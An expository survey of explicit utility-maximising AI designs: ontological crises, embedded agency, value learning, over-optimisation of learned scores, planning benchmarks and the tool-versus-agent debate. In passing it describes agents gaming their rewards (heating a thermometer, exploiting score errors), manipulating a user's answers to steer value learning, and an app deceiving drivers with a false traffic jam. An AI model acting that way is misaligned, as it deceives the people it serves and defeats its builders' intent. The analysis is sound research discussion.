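AIXI avoids the problem because its reward is part of its observations, and the set of possible observations never changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers this unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. For example, an agent rewarded when a thermometer reads 20 degrees can hold a lighter under the thermometer. An agent whose utility depends on the room's temperature uses the thermometer only as evidence, and has no reason to heat it because its model predicts that the room would stay cold.

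The second agent needs a model that represents the room, and it may later replace that model with a better one. Its utility function refers to states of the old model, which may not exist in the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

He proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the original utility function. The translation can be probabilistic, so that one new state corresponds partly to each of several old states. A program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models match as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting the effect directly. The predicted sensor readings should also be nearly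 the same in both models.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs matched each new end with the same old end, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place almost evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and everywhere else got 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the same translation would give the new fourth place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

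De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large models. It also matches models by structure alone, so an agent cannot use it to work out whether its builder would have counted carbon-14.

### An agent inside the world it models

The agents described so far stand outside the world they act on, like someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and sees pictures but is not in the game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this comparison to explain what AIXI leaves out. A real machine is part of its environment and much smaller than it.

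The difference in size between an agent and its world is enough to weaken the standard theory of learning. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of complete hypotheses about the world and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. An agent smaller than its world can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis, so the truth is never among its candidates and many theoretical guarantees no longer apply.

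Self-reference causes another problem. The expected-utility formula uses P(o | a), the probability of outcome o given action a, for every action, including the ones the agent won't take. If the agent understands its own program well enough to be certain that it won't take some action, it assigns that action probability 0, and P(o | a) becomes 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show that an agent that reasons by proof can do worse. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about how much money each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so brings more money than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10.

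If an agent choosing between $5 and $10 finds a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it takes the $5. The first half of the sentence is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an if-statement counts as true when its condition is false. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it true can also prove the sentence. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

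An agent that can rewrite its own program also has to judge whether a cleverer version will keep the same goals. It can't check every decision in advance if the new version reasons better than it does. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Löb's theorem also prevents a system from consistently trusting reasoning more powerful than its own.

Agents with limited time are also uncertain about logical facts. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, including the correct value of the billionth digit of pi. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit would do better to give each possible digit a probability of 10%, but it then needs new rules for updating these probabilities as it thinks.

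Engineers can build planners despite these problems. A chess program tries each move in its model and compares the results, rather than trying to deduce its next move from its own source code. Demski and Garrabrant describe their work as an informal survey of obstacles to a theory, and assume that real agents somehow manage to pick the $10. The obstacles are more serious for a machine that must reason about its own hardware, its successors or copies of itself.

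### What recent work on universal agents solves

Theorists have removed some of these obstacles for agents with unlimited computation. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a direct fix, in which AIXI predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They proved that if an adversary chooses the actions, this agent can fail to learn a world in which each reward copies the last action. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they sum to 1 fixes this for all deterministic worlds. A deployed agent would choose its own actions, so it might never produce the sequence of actions that causes the failure.

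Wyeth and Hutter rate an older design, reflective AIXI, more highly. It uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The agent's hypotheses can then include worlds that contain agents like itself. An algorithm can approximate a suitable oracle more and more closely, but the theory still assumes unlimited computation, and it isn't clear how the agent would go about improving itself.

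Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on reflective oracles to design agents with beliefs about whole universes, themselves included. Two agents that try to predict each other usually face an endless regress, because each prediction depends on the other. The paper's agents can make consistent predictions, and they treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The paper's agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself because it expects the copy to make the same choice, whereas betrayal is the rational choice under standard game theory.

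In both results, the agent still values reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace reward with any continuous utility function, roughly one for which events far enough in the future make very little difference, and prove that a best policy then exists. Without continuity, a best policy may not exist. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses it. It can always earn more by waiting one more step, so no policy is best.

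Their generalisation also requires the builder to decide what it means when a hypothesis stops making predictions. It could mean that the agent dies, or only that the hypothesis doesn't predict what comes next, in which case a cautious agent can assume the worst. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 each time. A risky action gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second and so on. If the end means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. But if it means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent should choose it instead of the safe one.

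The utility function scores histories of actions and observations. A builder could use it to make AIXI prefer almost any pattern of webcam images, but could not use it to refer to the diamonds in front of the camera.

### Learning the function from people

Builders may not have to write the utility function by hand. Beren Millidge argued in a 2023 essay, which Wyeth and Hutter cite, that advanced AI will have a learned one. A commenter on Arbital's page had earlier called the diamond problem an artefact of a toy example so simple that it tempts people to write down a definition. The commenter argued that an agent that learned what "programmer" means from its observations could use the same method again after its model of physics changed, but accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is still a real problem.

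The usual way to build a reward model is to show people pairs of results, ask which they prefer and fit scores to their answers. A common formula is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where r is the learned score. A difference of 2 means that people choose A about 88% of the time. These scores have spacing, which a maximiser needs, but the spacing reflects how reliably people choose A and not how much better they think it is. If almost everyone slightly prefers a clean kitchen with the lights off to the same kitchen with the lights on, the model will record a large gap. An agent that uses these scores to weigh gambles may then take serious risks to turn off a light.

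Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses a person's behaviour to look for a reward function that their actions would serve well. Since any behaviour fits some utility function, the learner also needs assumptions about which functions are plausible and how people make mistakes. For example, if a robot is designed to assume that its owner never makes mistakes, and she burns her toast, it will infer that she likes it burnt.

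In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that remains uncertain about its utility function and treats its experience as evidence about it. For each action, the agent calculates

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where h is a possible history and U a candidate utility function. The builder no longer supplies U but has to supply P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence. *value learners and wireheading*, an online discussion of the design, explains that this rule protects the agent from one kind of cheating. The agent gains nothing by physically overwriting its goals, because the rule determines which utility functions a history supports.

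The agent may still try to influence the evidence. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its owner wants tea or coffee. It can make good tea, worth 10 to a tea drinker, but only poor coffee, worth 6 to a coffee drinker. If it asks politely and each answer is equally likely, it expects 8. If it can pressure her into saying "tea", and the rule accepts that answer, it expects 10. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when certain types of agent have this incentive and presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

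If a system learns its goal from examples, its builders don't have to define the goal, but the examples can leave it ambiguous. Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine does what its builders programmed it to do, which may not be what they intended. When the goal is learned, this mismatch can come from the training data. For example, if real diamonds and convincing pictures of diamonds always occur together in the data, the data don't determine which of the two the system should value.

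### Searching hard against a learned score

A score that is right about nearly every plan can still be a bad guide for a powerful search. Suppose the true utility of plans is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a learned score is exactly right for almost all of them. One plan in 10,000 wrongly gets a score of 100, and these plans are no better than average. An agent that examines 100 plans will probably find none of them and will choose a plan worth about 9.9. An agent that examines a million plans will find about a hundred of them and choose one, which will be worth 5 on average.

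A satisficer with a threshold of 9 would examine about ten plans and accept one worth 9.5 on average. About once in a thousand times, it would accept a plan that the score overrates. With this score, the satisficer does almost as well as the agent that examines 100 plans, and much better than the one that examines a million.

If scoring errors are small and no more extreme than the real differences between plans, a larger search will keep finding better plans, though the chosen plan will be worse than its score suggests. The danger comes from rare, large errors, which are likely to be among plans unlike anything in the training data. Developers can reduce the risk by penalising plans that differ greatly from familiar ones, though they will miss some unusual plans that are good.

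People disagree about what an agent would do once its search had found such errors. Some expect it to chase noise in the score and behave incoherently, which would limit how much it could achieve. Others reply that maximising any utility function, however strange, produces coherent behaviour, so the agent would competently pursue something nobody intended. The answer probably depends on the kind of error. Scattered errors could keep changing the agent's target, whereas a sensor it can always fool would give it a stable goal.

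### Which designs face these difficulties?

Anyone who gives a system a task has to convey what counts as success. If the people labelling photographs for a diamond classifier mistake glass for diamond, the classifier will too. But a classifier or a reactive policy has to be right only about the situations it encounters, whereas a maximiser's utility function has to be right about every outcome its search can reach. The search also tends to select extreme outcomes that the builder may never have considered.

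Any system that chooses actions for their effect on a measurement may tamper with that measurement, whether or not it weighs outcomes by probability. A classifier doesn't choose actions this way, so it doesn't tamper with its camera, however bad its labels are. A tool AI that plans how to affect such a measurement may propose tampering, but a person can then refuse.

Ontological crises affect systems that replace their model of the world but keep a goal defined in terms of the old model. The designers of a navigation app avoid this problem by choosing both the map format and the score for each road. A trained policy with no separate utility function also avoids this form of the problem, though it may still behave badly in unfamiliar situations.

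Every design has to work with an incomplete model of the world. Only systems that reason about their own choices can face the five-and-ten problem, and a satisficer that reasons this way could face a version of it too. Over-optimisation can also happen without an explicit maximiser, because training is itself a search. A policy trained against a flawed reward model can learn behaviour that exploits the flaws without planning to.

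An explicit maximiser is more exposed to errors in its utility function because it must take the plan with the highest score, even if that plan is odd and scores only slightly higher than the others. This makes it hard to build a maximiser that does what its builder meant, but not to build one that maximises something. A builder who is content to maximise webcam images, or points in a game with fixed rules, avoids most of these difficulties.

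## How have hand-built maximisers fared against simpler designs?

Most of the evidence about hand-built maximisers comes from games and planning competitions, where the rules define success and often how the world works. The builder's main remaining problem is search. These conditions favour an explicit maximiser, so a simpler program's win under them is meaningful evidence for the simpler design.

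### A planner that ignored the probabilities

In 2004 the International Planning Competition added a track for problems in which actions can go wrong. The organisers gave every entrant a goal or reward and a complete world model, including the exact probability of each effect of each action, so the planners only had to do the search. Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005) report in *The First Probabilistic Track of IPC* that seven teams entered ten planners. Most of the planners treated the problems as Markov decision processes and reasoned about the probabilities, but the overall winner, FF-Replan, ignored them.

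*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that first simplified the problem by giving every action only its most likely effect. The program passed the result to FF, a fast planner for worlds without chance, and followed FF's plan until something unexpected happened. It then used FF to make a new plan from the state it had reached.

Each planner had 30 attempts at each of 20 problems, with 15 minutes per problem. The table adds up how often three planners reached the goal, using results that Yoon and colleagues published. The runner-up, mGPT, used the probabilities. The last column shows a later version of FF-Replan that did not compete.

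| Problems | FF-Replan as entered | mGPT | Later FF-Replan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Blocksworld and Boxworld problems (420 attempts) | 360 | 150 | 420 |
| 6 other problems (180 attempts) | 54 | 106 | 112 |

FF-Replan owed its win to the 14 problems in the first row. In Blocksworld, a robot stacks blocks and sometimes drops one on the table. In Boxworld, a truck delivering boxes sometimes arrives in the wrong city. In both, the intended effect is the most likely one and the planner can recover from a failure by trying again, so planning for every possible failure takes a lot of computation and gains little.

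FF-Replan did worse than mGPT on Tireworld, one of the other problems, reaching the goal in 7 of 30 attempts compared with mGPT's 16. In Tireworld, a car gets a flat tyre on 15% of its moves and is stranded if it has no spare. The shortest route takes nine moves and passes no spares, so the car completes it with probability 0.85<sup>9</sup>, or about 23%. A longer route that collects spares raises the chance to about 57%. FF-Replan planned as if tyres never went flat, so its planning didn't favour routes with spares.

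In another problem, a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a planner does worse if it ignores smaller differences in risk. The planner can move one or two disks at a time, and any disk it drops is lost for good. Moving single disks is safer until the largest disk has moved, and moving pairs is better afterwards. A planner that switches at the right moment succeeds 62% of the time, compared with 39% for one that always moves single disks and 37% for one that always moves pairs.

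FF-Replan's simplification could also make an easy problem impossible. In a travel problem, each attempt to finish boarding a plane succeeds only one time in 20, but the planner can repeat it without penalty. The most likely effect of an attempt is that nothing happens, so FF-Replan's version of the problem contained no way to board, and it failed all 30 times. The later version treated every possible effect as a separate action, as if the planner could choose the outcome, and it solved the travel problem every time.

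The later version also reached the goal slightly more often than mGPT on the six other problems, although this measure makes a planner that ignores costs look better than it is. In a second version of Tireworld, for example, a stranded driver can pay for roadside help. Younes and colleagues calculate that taking the short route and paying for help loses 29 points on average, whereas the best plan earns nearly 45.

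FF-Replan did not enter the next competition, in 2006, but its developers ran the later version on the competition's problems. It succeeded in 77% of attempts, averaged over the nine types of problem, against 54% for the official winner. In one domain, FF-Replan succeeded more than twice as often as the winner, but its successful attempts took 588 actions on average, compared with the winner's 20.

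Yoon and colleagues attributed these results to the competition problems, most of which did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, responded to FF-Replan's success by describing a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems, on which replanning can do badly. Yoon and colleagues also improved FF-Replan's performance on a problem with exploding blocks by simulating each possible next action several times, letting FF-Replan finish each attempt, and comparing the average results. This method brings back a small amount of expected-utility reasoning where mistakes are permanent.

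FF-Replan still had a world model, a goal and a search. The competition is therefore evidence that weighing every outcome by its probability can do more harm than good, but it provides little evidence about whether a builder could skip planning altogether.

### A small AIXI that learned its own model

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built an agent closer to the theoretical ideal. It was not given the rules of its game and had to learn them while playing. The reward came from the game, but the researchers supplied a family of possible world models and a search method, each a practical replacement for a part of AIXI that no computer can run.

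In place of all computer programs, the agent considered prediction trees. A tree looks at the most recent bits of the agent's history and gives a probability for the next bit. Suppose that after a certain pattern the next bit has been 1 three times and 0 once. The estimated chance of another 1 is then

$$\frac{3 + \tfrac{1}{2}}{4 + 1} = 0.7$$

The agent averaged the predictions of every tree up to a fixed depth (as much as 96 bits) and gave simpler trees more weight, as AIXI does with programs. The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with depth, but an existing algorithm, context tree weighting, computes the exact average in time proportional to the depth.

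In place of a full search, the agent sampled possible futures. At each point in a simulated future it chose the action a with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

where h is the history so far. The first term is the average reward that followed this action in earlier simulations, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The search looks m steps ahead, and each reward lies between α and β.) The second term favours actions that the agent has rarely tried: T(h) counts the simulations that reached this point, T(ha) counts those that then took action a, and C sets how much exploring to do. With more simulations, the estimates approach the true expected values under the agent's model.

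The researchers tested the agent on eight small games and reported the resources it needed to play each one at or near the best possible level. The figures below are for four of the games, run on a workstation with two four-core processors.

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulated futures per move | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze of four cells in a row | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
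| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

The opponent in noughts and crosses moved at random, so half a million steps is a lot of practice for such an easy task.

The Tiger problem shows why an agent needs to track probabilities. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, finding the gold earns 10, and listening takes away 1 point and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. After one report of the tiger's location, opening the other door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second report agrees with the first, the chance of being right rises to 97% and the expected value to about 6.7. An agent that acted only on the tiger's most likely location would open a door after the first report and lose points on average.

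The agent matched or beat the better of two earlier learning algorithms on all eight games. But those algorithms needed less computation per move on small problems, because they learned the value of each action and chose the best one without searching.

Veness and colleagues also replaced the agent's search with a simpler method that tried each possible next action and then simulated random moves. This made little or no difference on seven of the eight games. On the other, a version of Tiger in which the agent must listen while sitting and then stand up before opening a door, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. They concluded that on most of their games an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

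Their largest test was a version of Pacman with about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states, in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill. The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect the method to handle real images or sound. They also had to force the agent to try random actions, because properly calculating the value of exploring would have taken too long.

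### AlphaZero and the value of a good guess

A game-playing program can skip most of its search if it can identify which moves are worth examining. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which was built on this principle. The programmers supplied the rules, the search algorithm and the utilities (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and the program learned everything else about good play through training.

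AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, which reflects how promising the move looks, and a value, which estimates the expected result of the game. To choose a move, AlphaZero simulates a series of continuations, following moves that have a high probability, a high average value so far and few previous visits. When it reaches a position it hasn't examined, it uses the network's value instead of playing the game to the end. It then favours the move it visited most.

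The program learns by playing against itself, starting with random parameters. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted value v and the actual result z. The second pushes the network's move probabilities, **p**, towards the proportions in which the search visited the moves, **π**. The third keeps the network's parameters, θ, small. Since the search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, the network learns to predict what a search would find. The next search then starts from better predictions and goes further.

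AlphaZero scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and these numbers affect how it plays. They give a certain draw the same value as an even chance of winning or losing. If a win were worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0, as in football leagues, the program would choose the gamble, which would be worth 1.5 points on average. The programmers had to choose values for only three outcomes.

In chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws. It also won 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier version of itself. Self-play used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI processors, and training the network used another 64. With this hardware, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training.

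Stockfish is also an explicit maximiser, but it scores positions using human-designed features such as king safety. The match therefore compared two ways of guiding a search. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, almost 900 times fewer than Stockfish's 70 million, but its learned method for choosing which moves to consider more than made up for the difference.

Silver and colleagues used nearly the same settings for all three games, which suggests that the method is general. But the textbook *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, and a builder who wants another game has to supply its rules and train again.

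MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, removed the need to program the rules into the search. It has three learned parts. The first turns recent observations into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward. The third estimates the value of an internal state and how promising each action from it is. MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, but through these predicted states instead of real board positions.

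During training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and predicts several steps ahead from the first position. Training then corrects errors in the predicted rewards, values and move choices. The internal state doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen, so the model can leave out whatever doesn't affect the score. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games, though the games still supplied the score. This design solves much of the problem of building a world model, but it makes the model harder to interpret, so nobody could write a utility function about diamonds in terms of MuZero's internal states.

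### Playing well without looking ahead

A network that has learned from search may need search less. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had a rating of 5,185 at Go when it searched and 3,055 when its network picked moves alone, which is much weaker but still strong play. MuZero's designers found that a single simulation per move was enough for good results in Atari games, which they took as a sign that the network had learned to provide most of the benefit of searching.

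In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind took this idea much further in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with 270 million parameters. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate, without simulating any replies. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but its rating against other chess programs was only about 2,300.

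The program needs less computation during play because Stockfish had already done the searching. The researchers took 10 million human games and had Stockfish score every legal move in the positions, which produced about 15 billion scores. At 50 milliseconds per score, that is roughly 24 years of work for one copy of the engine. A builder with no maximiser to copy would need another source of scores.

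Playing without looking ahead has its own weaknesses. In a won position, many moves have an estimated chance of winning close to 100%. Because the program follows no plan from one move to the next, it can keep choosing such moves without finishing the game. The network's only input is the current position, so it can't detect that it is about to repeat an earlier position and allow a draw.

The program falls between the categories because it compares actions by an estimated score, as a maximiser does, but has no model it can run forward to simulate their outcomes. Whether networks like this perform some kind of search internally is a separate question about what training produces.

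### Models used for practice and models used for planning

Engineers divide reinforcement learning into model-based methods, which learn to predict the results of actions, and model-free methods, which learn what to do directly from trial and error. In 2019 OpenAI Five, a model-free system, beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game with hidden information and matches of about 45 minutes. It had practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. Few tasks outside a simulator allow anything like that much trial and error, which is the main practical argument for learning a model.

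DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, reduces the need for real experience by training a policy mostly on sequences of events that a learned model generates. A second network estimates the rewards that will come after each sequence ends. With one set of settings, DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks, and it was the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human examples. Its 2025 successor, Dreamer 4, learned to do so from recorded play alone.

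DreamerV3's policy trains inside a learned world model, but it chooses each action directly, without searching through that model. This avoids the computation of planning at every step, but like other stored habits, the policy tends to do worse in unfamiliar situations. As with MuZero, the people who set up the task choose the reward. In Minecraft, they rewarded the steps on the way to a diamond, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe.

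Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2022 for machines that plan when they need to act. His design, which he later called objective-driven AI, has a learned world model, a module that scores predicted states by their cost, and an actor that searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising a utility equal to the negative of that cost. The designers would fix part of the cost by hand, including safety constraints, and a trained component would estimate future costs. LeCun also wanted the machine to turn frequently used plans into quick reactions, because planning everything would be too slow.

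Meta tested part of this proposal on real robots with V-JEPA 2, released in 2025. It first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict missing parts of a scene in an abstract, compressed form. It then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach the network how a robot arm's actions change the scene. To give the robot a task, a person provides a picture of the desired result. The planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture when both are in the network's compressed form. The robot carries out the first action in that sequence and plans again.

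The robots picked up and placed objects in two laboratories from which the system had no training data, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the object. The system took about 16 seconds to plan each action. For longer tasks, people had to provide pictures of the intermediate steps, so they did some of the planning.

V-JEPA 2 resembles FF-Replan more than AIXI. It predicts one result for each sequence of actions, ignores how likely other results are, and relies on replanning to correct mistakes. Its objective is also narrow. Distance from a goal picture is a workable score for moving a cup, but it would be a poor guide to whether the robot had knocked over something outside the frame.

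### When the extra work is worth it

Planning with probabilities has been worth the extra work where mistakes are hard to undo and the planner can predict them. Collecting spare tyres and listening twice for the tiger both accept a small loss now to avoid a larger one later, but neither has any benefit in a plan that assumes the most likely outcome. When failures are easy to repair, making a rough plan and replanning quickly works better, particularly under a time limit.

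Deep search has helped most in board games, because programmers can give the machine an exact model that takes very little computation to run, and because a single overlooked reply can lose the game. Neither condition holds for a kitchen robot. Its predictions get less reliable with every step, and each one takes far more computation than simulating a chess move. V-JEPA 2 takes 16 seconds to plan each action, which would be fast enough for chess at a minute per move but is too slow for catching a falling glass.

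A builder can also do the search during training and leave most of it out of the finished system, as was done with the chess transformer. This makes sense if the system will make the same kinds of decision millions of times, since the computation used for the search is spread over all of them. Like the delivery robot's stored list of routes, such a system works less well in situations that nobody covered in advance.

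All these systems had a score that was simple to compute, even when the world model and value estimates were learned in training. Better methods for learning models and guiding searches have made explicit maximisers much easier to build for tasks with such a score, but they have helped far less where the goal is hard to score.

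## Are tools and narrow systems easier to build than agents?

AlphaZero plays the moves it calculates, but much useful software, such as a navigation app, leaves the acting to people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 and 2012 that we should expect advanced AI to work this way too.

### A tool with a maximiser inside

Karnofsky developed the idea in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss a sketch of a program that would work like Google Maps for any problem. The program turns the user's request into a utility function. For every possible action, it predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data and scores it, keeping track of the best action so far. It then reports the best action and its predicted consequences.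 If the user doesn't like the answer, she can change the request and run the program again.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) described tools and agents as differing in only one step. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including other actions that scored well, while the agent carries out that action.

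Karnofsky thought that the tool should be the "default picture" of advanced AI because practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did. Watson, IBM's quiz program, answered questions aloud, but it could just as easily have displayed its top answers with a score for each. He also suggested, less confidently, that intelligence involves listing and scoring possible actions before acting. If these stages are separate in the code, a programmer can leave out the instruction to act.

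Karnofsky's 2011 sketch of a tool AI has the three parts of an explicit maximiser: a utility function, a world model and a search for the action with the highest score. It lacks only the averaging over probabilities, because it predicts one outcome per action. Karnofsky wrote that such a tool has no driving utility function, but the one he sketched still optimises. It differs from an agent in that it doesn't carry out the action it finds.

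Tallinn asked whether a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool and acted on its answers would turn the tool into an agent. Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely", because a program that could only send data over the internet might achieve less than a well-funded person. On this design, the tool is easier to build only because the agent also needs one short loop.

Making that loop reliable can take much more work than writing it. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and the system gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing the plan without a mistake is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. If a person checks every step and catches nine mistakes in ten, the chance rises to about 90%. The builder of a tool can leave this checking to the user, but an agent has to be more accurate or able to notice and repair its own mistakes.

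### What the sketch leaves out

Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, argued in 2012 that a general planning tool would be very hard to build. It would have to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of any action, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain that plan to a person. None of these abilities existed in general form, and an agent would need most of them too. He expected building either one safely to take much the same skills.

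Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard the search could be. Anyone can check whether a sequence of moves solves the cube, but there is no perfect way to measure how far a position is from the solution. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that could make such advances for its users would have to do original computer science.

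Explaining the plan is difficult too. Deep Blue chose chess moves by searching billions of possible continuations, too many for a person to follow. A tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but biologists might be unable to confirm that the protein folds as predicted. If the builder rewards explanations that users accept, the program starts to choose its words for their effect on people.

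This last problem depends on what the program scores. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, distinguishes between advice that a system optimises for its results and advice about the results of each option. The first kind of system chooses the message m with the highest value of

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid \text{user reads } m)\, U(o)$$

The second reports, for each action a, the value of

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid \text{user does } a)\, U(o)$$

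Suppose a driver prefers a slow road along the coast. One navigation app chooses what to tell the driver by maximising a utility function that favours early arrival, so it can raise its expected utility by reporting a false traffic jam on the coast road. A second app reports its prediction for each road, and a false jam would only make its prediction wrong. But a developer who trains an app on how soon its users arrive has chosen the first design, perhaps without realising it. Drexler accepts that competition may favour systems that produce perversely appealing messages.

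Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the natural choice for developers. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's. Karnofsky's examples were programs that people use through a screen, which are the ones people notice. Software tends to act alone when asking a person would be more trouble than the occasional mistake, so the number of programs of each type reflects what was worth automating more than what was easy to build.

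By 2016 Karnofsky had partly changed his mind. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then helped to run, he said that reinforcement learning may make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He also thought that deep learning made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers. He still saw potential in tools, but now saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

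In 2011 he had expected people to write the important algorithms themselves, as they had for chess. A programmer who writes a planner can have it print its calculations instead of acting on them, but a policy trained by trial and error may output only an action. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, chose its moves without listing alternatives and their predicted consequences, so it had no list to show a user. A person could still approve each move before the system made it, but would have little information to judge it by. Anyone who wanted a tool in Karnofsky's sense would have to add a world model and a way to explain its predictions.

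### Are agents more useful?

Even if tools are easier to build, developers may go on to build agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are more useful than tools because they act, and become more intelligent because they can choose their own data, computation and experiments.

The first advantage comes partly from speed. If a person takes up a share h of the time needed for a task, and the machine's part becomes k times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

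$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

By Amdahl's law, if the person accounts for half the time a task takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. Waiting for the person would be crippling in high-frequency trading, where programs compete to place orders first.

People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, according to the essay, games were increasingly decided by human errors that the opposing program could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square. People who rely on a tool also lose the skill they would need to check it, as drivers who always follow GPS directions do.

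The argument from speed is much weaker where the rest of the process is slow. One of the essay's own examples is a tool that predicts which chemicals will work as drugs. Clinical trials take years, so a week spent reviewing the tool's suggestions makes almost no difference. Removing people can also be expensive. The essay cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system malfunctioned in 2012 and lost huge sums before staff could stop it. According to the essay, regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but the pressure to adopt them is likely to continue.

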